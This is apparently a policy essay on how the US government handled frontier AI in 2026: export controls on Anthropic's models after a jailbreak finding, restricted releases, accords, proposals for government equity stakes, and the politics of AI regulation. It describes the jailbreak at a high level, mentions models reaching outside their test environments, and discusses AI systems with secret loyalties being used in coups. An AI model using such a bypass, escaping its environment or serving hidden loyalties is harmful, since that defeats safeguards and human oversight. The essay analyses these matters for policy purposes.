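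The government could reply that access lets foreign companies copy some of the technology by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein was more generous, and thought that export law, unlike the supply-chain designation, gave the government a plausible framework. He considered the model weights the clearest case, but a control on them would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

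On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the notice process in the law it cited, and whether other models had the same abilities. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after that, leaving no order for the court to strike down.

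### What the bypass could do

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Universal jailbreaks unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, while narrow ones unlock a single behaviour. Anthropic described Amazon's technique as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Amazon's researchers had found a number of vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, obtained code that demonstrated how to exploit one.

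David Sacks gave a different account, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. The two accounts differ more on how serious the bypass was than on the sequence of events. A company that thought the finding was trivial might well refuse to withdraw its main product over it.

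Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from models on the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" before and after the dispute.

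These tests show what Amazon's prompts obtained, but an official could reasonably have worried about what other prompts might obtain. Fable contains the same model as Mythos, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered dangerous. The company had also said it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. This is a reasonable case for a pause of a few days while experts checked, but a weaker one for 18 days. Government testers had also helped probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, which weakens the case further. One official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which suggests that the underlying ability worried officials more than Amazon's particular method.

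Others suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, as saying he could not tell whether the order was part of a legal campaign against one company or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic because it had spent months describing its product in terms normally used for munitions.

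### How the controls ended

Commerce withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first, which makes sense if the aim was to prevent misuse, because officials knew who its users were. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

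In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides no hearing or appeal.

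### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A person familiar with the matter explained that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested the model.

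OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June. Altman told employees that the company did not prefer this arrangement for the long term. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them (quoted in Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July.

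When Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. This was legally correct, since no statute or regulation required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen its closest competitor lose its two best models in one evening. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler was more candid than the White House. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

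The administration was also cautious with OpenAI, a company it was not fighting, which weakens the theory that its action against Anthropic was only retaliation. Some suspicion remains because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch, although officials say they asked Anthropic first. OpenAI had been showing officials its model since before the Fable order, so its cooperation was not purely a reaction to what happened to Anthropic.

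### What binds the companies

In early August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting accepted the framework but officials decided not to publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so small developers that had not been at the meeting could not read the terms their larger competitors had accepted.

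On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to do the same, and make a board committee responsible for all three. The accord followed several incidents in which models had reached outside their test environments. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and gives the government no part in the checks.

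The only general rule that followed came in November, when BIS issued controls on advanced chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. In June BIS had treated the use of a model as an export, but in November it returned to a more conventional legal theory and dealt with remote computing by controlling where the chips go.

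| Federal measure | Legal force for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | None, though it directs federal agencies |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Binding on one company until 30 June |
| Request to OpenAI, June | None |
| Lutnick's letter, 30 June | Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments |
| Testing framework, August | None, and unpublished |
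| White House accord, 29 September | None |
| BIS rule, effective 19 November | Binding, but covers chips and data centres, not access to models |

### What the restrictions did to the companies' lead

The government acted against Anthropic within about a day of hearing from Amazon, whereas the antitrust case against Google took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies. Officials could act quickly because they only wanted to stop strangers from using a product, and a letter was enough for that. Neither company had to give up a model, train smaller ones or share anything with a rival.

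The restrictions may have slightly favoured the companies. For a few weeks the government created the situation that worries Ajeya Cotra, in which a company uses a better model internally than outsiders can buy. Anthropic's American staff could still use the models, but the letter barred its foreign researchers from them, which could have slowed the company's work if it had lasted. The effect was too brief to matter much in 2026, though a long restriction during a period of rapid automated research would matter more.

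### Is lasting control developing?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalization, in which the state increasingly directs companies that remain private, is already under way in the United States and may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. In its account, each dispute like these exposes the lack of a settled authority, and agencies use it to ask for more power. They begin with testing and reporting, then decide who may use certain models, and eventually draw the companies into military work. Transformer argued in June that the government had already created a licensing system, though an arbitrary one.

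Rasser thinks the same events show that an institution is missing, because nobody whom both sides trusted could check Amazon's claim. Officials therefore had to choose between doing nothing and issuing an order that shut down two models worldwide. He proposes an independent agency that could review an urgent claim in 72 hours and then choose a remedy to fit the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call for a repair and some monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would have to give its reasons in writing within 30 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal two days before the letter arrived, calling for mandatory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

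The two views imply different outcomes in the months after June. If control is accumulating, each intervention should give the next official something to use, such as a legal power, a published standard or a larger staff. If June instead showed a lack of control, officials should have much the same powers, standards and staff in the next dispute as they had in the last.

Some of the government's practices from June have continued. The request to OpenAI came within two weeks of the order to Anthropic, the August framework brought in the other large developers, and Kessler's remark shows that officials see the June letter as a threat they can repeat. But none of the later measures gave an agency clear authority to hold back a model. The September accord left the checking to company boards and the auditors they hire, and the November rule removed the only published control on model weights.

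Members of Congress have proposed further measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down an advanced model in an emergency, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report dangerous capabilities and serious incidents within seven days (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages*). Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, urged Congress to settle the separate question of who may order a shutdown.

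So far, Rasser's view fits better. Since June, the government's control has depended mostly on the companies' willingness to cooperate, supported by a disputed reading of export law. A developer that refused to cooperate might win in court, and a president with other priorities could stop asking. Parliament did build up control over the East India Company, but through statutes that remained in force when ministries changed. The first serious one took eight years, so six months is too short to rule out the same development in Washington.

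## Could a government own or take over a leading AI company?

The licence order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models off the market but left the company with its owners, managers and computers. A government that wants more lasting control could acquire shares, obtain a veto over certain decisions, force the company to fill government orders, organise a joint project or seize the company. Under American law, shares and vetoes are fairly easy to arrange if the company agrees, but seizure is very hard.

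### Shares in Intel and a veto at U.S. Steel

The US government's purchase of Intel stock is the recent model for a minority stake. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy $8.9 billion of stock in the American chipmaker, nearly 10% of the company, and became its largest shareholder, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The money came from grants for chip manufacturing. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) gives $11.1 billion, which includes grants Intel had already received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

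At U.S. Steel, the government got a veto instead. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company in June 2025, the government demanded a golden share, which carries veto rights and usually no claim on profits. The share lets the government block plant closures and some other major decisions. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected.

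Intel was waiting for its grants, and Nippon needed approval because the president can block a foreign takeover on security grounds. A leading AI company that raises its money privately and has no foreign buyer needs neither, so the government would have to bargain with contracts or export licences. It is unclear how far the law allows that. In 2008 the Federal Reserve took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and a federal judge later ruled that the law on emergency loans had not allowed it to demand shares. An appeals court threw the case out because the claim belonged to AIG and not to the shareholder who had sued, which left the question open. A president who offered to lift a restriction on a model in exchange for stock would probably face the same legal challenge.

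### The equity proposals of 2026

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in talks to give the government 5% of its shares. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) put the value at about $42.6 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading American AI company to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

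The plan may need an act of Congress. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no president can create such a fund by executive order (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders on 18 June would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to give the public half their stock. According to an early PYMNTS report, *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, the government would also get equal representation on each company's board. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* does not mention board seats. Instead, a seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the public's shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". Companies such as Google would also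 have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest of their business.

President Trump has shown interest in government stakes in AI companies but has been vague about them. In June he told reporters that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in an interview published on 1 October he ruled out nationalising the AI companies but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares. He said the Intel stake had already made the government about $60 billion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, opposed even partial ownership in September, saying "We don't want government to get in the middle" (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*).

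| Arrangement | Share of the company | Say over its decisions | Money for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | Nearly 10% | Very little | Dividends, or a profit if the government sells |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | None beyond the golden share | Veto over listed decisions | None |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% of each leading company | None proposed | Dividends from a fund |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes | 5% of the fund's value each year |

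Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each American, so the promised payments would use almost all the money at first and leave little for health care or housing. A fund that owned 5% of the same companies would be a tenth of the size and pay about $100 a person.

Even these sums depend on profits that most AI companies do not yet make. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its stock and would have to rely on dividends. Since it would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive its $350 billion. Fortune (2026) used the phrase "a bailout in a blazer" to describe a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year.

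Half the votes would give the commission real power, though less than Sanders suggests. Directors and executives decide which model to train and when to release it, so the commission would have to exert its influence mainly by voting for directors. The bill appears to take half of every class of stock, including the special shares that let the founders of Google and Meta outvote everyone else. A 5% holder would have almost no influence at either company. Norway's national fund, which Sanders admires, limits itself to 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

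Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and that label would matter in court because the government does not have to compensate people it taxes. The Fifth Amendment does require "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one season, had taken their property. AI companies would surely compare their shares to the raisins. The government could reply that Congress has broad power to tax and that the raisin programme was not a tax. The bill would first have to pass Congress and survive Trump's likely veto.

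A purely financial stake could weaken the government's willingness to limit a company. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and that the government would then gain from the company's growth. The British Treasury was in the same position after the East India Company began paying it in 1767. OpenAI's offer also became public while officials were still deciding who could use GPT-5.6. Altman may sincerely want to share the wealth, but a company awaiting such a decision has an obvious reason to make the government a part-owner.

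### Forcing a company to supply the state

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act involved no change of ownership. The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. The government pays for what it gets. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

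The Defense Production Act works well when the government wants more of something a company already sells, such as steel plate or computing time. Federal rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude for mass surveillance. Hegseth's lawyers could have answered that the army wanted the same model under a different contract. Their case would have been weaker if the army had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, since it would then have been ordering a new product.

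In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded that what the Act allowed depended on what the government was demanding, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides. No court had to settle the matter. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation.

### The steel mills and the limits of seizure

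On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman said a strike would endanger them. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law had authorised the seizure, and the Court held that the president's role as commander-in-chief did not allow him to seize private factories at home. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

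Later judges have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected, in 1947, giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

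A president who seized an AI company today would also lack clear legal authority. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, and a court could read that as a decision to deny the president that power. A 1948 law on conscription still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. It was written for factories, and nobody knows whether a court would extend it to a company whose main product is software and whose computers often belong to someone else. Congress could remove these doubts by passing a law that authorizes the takeover, as it did in 1918 before President Wilson took over the telephone lines.

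Even a lawful seizure would be expensive, because the government would normally have to pay the company's full market value. In June, the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reported that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. That is close to a year of American military spending. A temporary takeover would cost less. After the government ran the country's coal mines during the Second World War, the Supreme Court made it reimburse one company for about $2,200 in losses caused by its operation of the mines.

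Paying for an AI company would not secure everything that makes it valuable, because the government cannot force researchers to stay, and many could find work abroad or with a competitor. A seizure could also do the owners lasting damage, which Truman's seizure of the steel mills could not. He held the mills for eight weeks and returned them largely unchanged. In eight weeks, officials could copy a model's weights and use them secretly, and a court order to return the company would not reliably undo that. Youngstown therefore protects an AI company well only if a judge acts within hours or days.

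### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024 that the US government could probably control AI companies without seizing them. In their model of soft nationalization, they assume that Washington wants to keep its military and technological lead, so officials will look for ways to control AI as it becomes more important to that lead. Officials can choose from about a dozen kinds of measure, including inspections, limits on customers, security checks on staff, restrictions on computing power, and shares in the companies. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to combine whichever measures meet its immediate security concern without too much legal or political difficulty, and to add stronger ones if the concern grows, with full nationalization as a last resort.

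In this model, control of a few uses matters more than ownership. A government does not need to manage a chatbot's subscriptions to keep a hacking tool from China. Cheng and Katzke also point to practical obstacles to a takeover. The AI industry had attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding, whereas the state built the first atomic bombs itself. Google's AI research is closely tied to its other products, so removing it would damage a large public company.

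The model's weakness is that most of these obstacles matter less the more frightened officials are. Shareholder lawsuits and a falling stock market would deter a government that sees AI as an important industry, but would do much less to deter one that expects a rival power to gain a decisive weapon within a year.

Events in 2026 fit the early part of the model fairly well. Officials tested models, approved OpenAI's customers and restricted Anthropic's releases, but they did not limit what either company could train. They withdrew the strongest measure after 18 days, so the steady increase in control that Cheng and Katzke predict has not yet happened.

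A government-led consortium would be a larger step. Agencies can already pay several companies to work on one project, and the Defense Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. The main obstacles are getting companies to agree and funding the project. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres would expect a large government contribution, which only Congress can provide.

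### A forecast from eleven people

In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked a panel to assume that someone in the United States develops an AI system by the end of 2035 that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. The panel then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first such system. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model to use as it sees fit. Regulating the project or buying the model afterwards would not be enough.

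The panel consisted of six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Defense Department or the CIA. They met online for three hours, made private estimates, read one another's reasons, discussed them and revised their numbers. Their average estimate was 34%, with the experts averaging 40% and the forecasters 28%.

| How the government might lead | Average estimate |
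|---|---|
| A consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| A contract with one private company | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization of one company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

The panel also estimated a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it.

The panellists were very uncertain. Each gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the estimate an ideal forecaster would make with all the available information, and the average range ran from 11% to 61%. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The government had led 78% of the very expensive American projects on the organisers' list but only 23% of past advances in AI, so the answer depends on which of these advanced AI resembles more. A model that gave equal weight to all five of the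 organisers' historical categories produced 59%, which the panel evidently thought too high. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 13% for a similar question.

Nothing the US government has done since would count as a government-led project. The June letter controlled who could use finished models, and a 5% stake would not let officials start or stop training. Hegseth's threat came closest to compulsion, but it concerned a model that Anthropic had already built. Trump's statement in October lowers the chance of nationalization while he is president, but his term ends in January 2029 and the forecast runs to 2035.

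Some panellists thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise a project, partly because a tenfold speed-up in research would not be an obvious public event. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic strengthens that argument. If a company reaches a tenfold speed-up within two or three years, a consortium that still needs money from Congress would probably be too late.

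### The danger of a state with the best AI

A takeover would give people who already command an army control of the most advanced AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why this could be more dangerous than leaving it with the company. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many helpers. The Soviet hardliners' coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems trained to obey him would not face that kind of refusal.

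Davidson and colleagues describe two other routes. In one, the army adopts AI systems that already have secret loyalties. In the other, a small group has exclusive use of the best systems. Both resemble the dangers Ajeya Cotra sees in a private company, and company executives could attempt either. But executives would still have to overcome the police and the armed forces, whereas a president would start with control of both.

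Government ownership would also remove a source of resistance. Newspapers covered Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance, and the dispute went to two courts. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, there would have been no contract to dispute and probably no public argument. An employee might have objected, but secrecy laws could have kept the objection from Congress and the public.

The best reply is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Congress can also investigate an agency, and courts can block its actions. These checks work better against gradual abuse than against a sudden coup, and they depend on how the project is organised. Sanders's bipartisan commission would spread control more widely than a secret military programme, but the commission might not stay independent. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite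 a law that limited his power to do so.

Adam Thierer objects to state control of AI more generally in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that each major technological revolution brings demands for central management or public ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security or jobs. This is a good reason to distrust such demands when they are only a reflex. But the United States put nuclear weapons under state ownership, and few people now think that was a mistake. We therefore cannot infer from Thierer's pattern whether AI is more like the internet or nuclear weapons, and AI may have features of both.

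DeHaven's objection applies even to a small stake. The government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and he argues that it cannot do these things neutrally if it is also an owner. A government with a stake in some companies might protect them from competitors, which would increase the concentration that public ownership was supposed to reduce.

Davidson and colleagues recommend keeping power divided. They want AI companies to give several parties access to their best systems and to check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. A government could follow this advice while holding shares in several companies, but it could hardly do so after merging them into one national project.

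In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for AI, the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies develop frontier models together with private companies. He argues that this could be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by a single state. Allied governments would have their own reasons to object if an American president tried to use the system for personal ends.

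Objections from the partners Belfield describes would matter only if those partners held something the project needed, such as part of the computing power or a key to the model. Britain sent scientists to help build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. The partners would need firmer guarantees than Britain had, and would have to get them before the project succeeded.

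## Have divisions among leaders and voters weakened the American response?

By December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI, and most of the federal response consisted of presidential orders, letters and voluntary accords. Divisions among leaders and voters would explain this under Randall Schweller's theory. But Americans are divided on many issues, so division alone is weak evidence for that explanation. Stronger evidence would be a particular measure that failed because of a division, or cases in which the same politicians acted when they agreed.

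### What politicians fear

Fear of company power is strongest on the left of the Democratic Party. After the November election Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the new majority must protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia, complained that tech leaders "build bunkers" while warning that their own product could wipe out humanity. All three attacked the industry and its rich owners, but none singled out a company for being ahead of the others, which is the danger Ajeya Cotra describes.

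Other Democrats are more worried about holding the industry back. Jimmy Panetta of California has concerns about AI but wants federal law to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

President Trump has called anxieties about AI a "hoax" and argues that regulation would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, The National reported. Some Republicans disagree with him. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, supports state rules on AI. Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Nathaniel Moran of Texas and two Democrats co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

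Another group, including Emil Michael at the Pentagon, fears state control. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that eliminating office jobs while refusing to help the military would lead to nationalization. Futurism, however, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that it might be better if the government built human-level AI, though he did not think this likely.

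These fears lead to conflicting remedies. A politician who mainly fears China wants the leading American companies to grow, while one who fears the companies wants to shrink them or give the public half their shares, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes. Someone who fears the state will resist public ownership most. Audits and incident reports are easier to agree on because they are useful whichever danger turns out to be real. Consensus, Schweller's first variable, is therefore weak on company power and moderate on safety checks.

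Congress came closer to agreement on restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November both Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. Leaders of both parties named the same danger and a similar remedy. A scandal also prompted them, as the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just resigned over a relationship that worried intelligence officials. The comparison supports Schweller, but it cannot separate the effect of consensus from that of the scandal.

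### Agencies that disagree about Anthropic

On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (CNA, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*). Companies on the list could receive faster export licences, federal financing and help with their overseas business (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*).

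Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was expected to announce the list. His department had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models in June and was now preparing to help the company sell to them. That same week, government lawyers defended in court the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon regards Anthropic's independence as a danger, while the champions plan treats the company's growth as a national asset. These judgements conflict, even though a government could consistently keep a model out of its weapons and still prefer that foreign hospitals buy it instead of a Chinese one. Policy does not show that anyone in the White House has reconciled the two judgements.

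Leaders are similarly divided over chip exports. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping that chip model to China.

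Democrats also disagree about who will be in charge. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee heads are lobbying against it because it would take over part of their work. This is an ordinary dispute about jurisdiction, but it could delay a bill as much as a disagreement about the danger could.

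Elite cohesion is therefore low in the executive branch and somewhat higher in Congress. Most measures came from the executive alone, agencies contradicted one another, and the Trump administration repealed the Biden-era rule on chips and model weights, all of which would be expected from divided leaders. This evidence is not conclusive, because presidents usually act before Congress does, even when everyone agrees. Lasting factions also had little to do with Trump's postponement of his own order in May.

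### Companies on both sides of the election

AI companies and their investors funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

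| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other safety advocates |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |
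| The Bores primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public First on condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). A tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) counted $79 million in spending by the networks across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals are higher, presumably in part because they include state races.

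Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent the most in such a race on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million on the midterms, and most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

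The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had removed an opponent without clearly gaining an ally. OpenAI employees objected to its campaign, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who then supported the state regulations its donors opposed.

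Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that the real purpose was to frighten legislators away from the subject. Successful intimidation would be hard to detect, since nobody records the bills that members decide not to write. Still, members of both parties kept introducing AI bills after Bores lost, and dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to the technology companies.

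The money probably matters more for blocking laws than for passing them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats in January. An industry can block a bill with 41 senators, while the bill's supporters need at least four Republicans to pass it and at least eleven to override a veto by Trump.

Political spending has also tied AI companies to the parties. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. Democrats who investigate these men next year may be worried about concentrated power or may be punishing their opponents' donors, and Republicans will suspect the latter.

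### The dispute over state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. The federal rule can be a ceiling or a floor. Suppose it requires one safety audit a year and a state requires two. The state must drop the second audit requirement if the federal rule is a ceiling, but can keep it if the rule is a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws.

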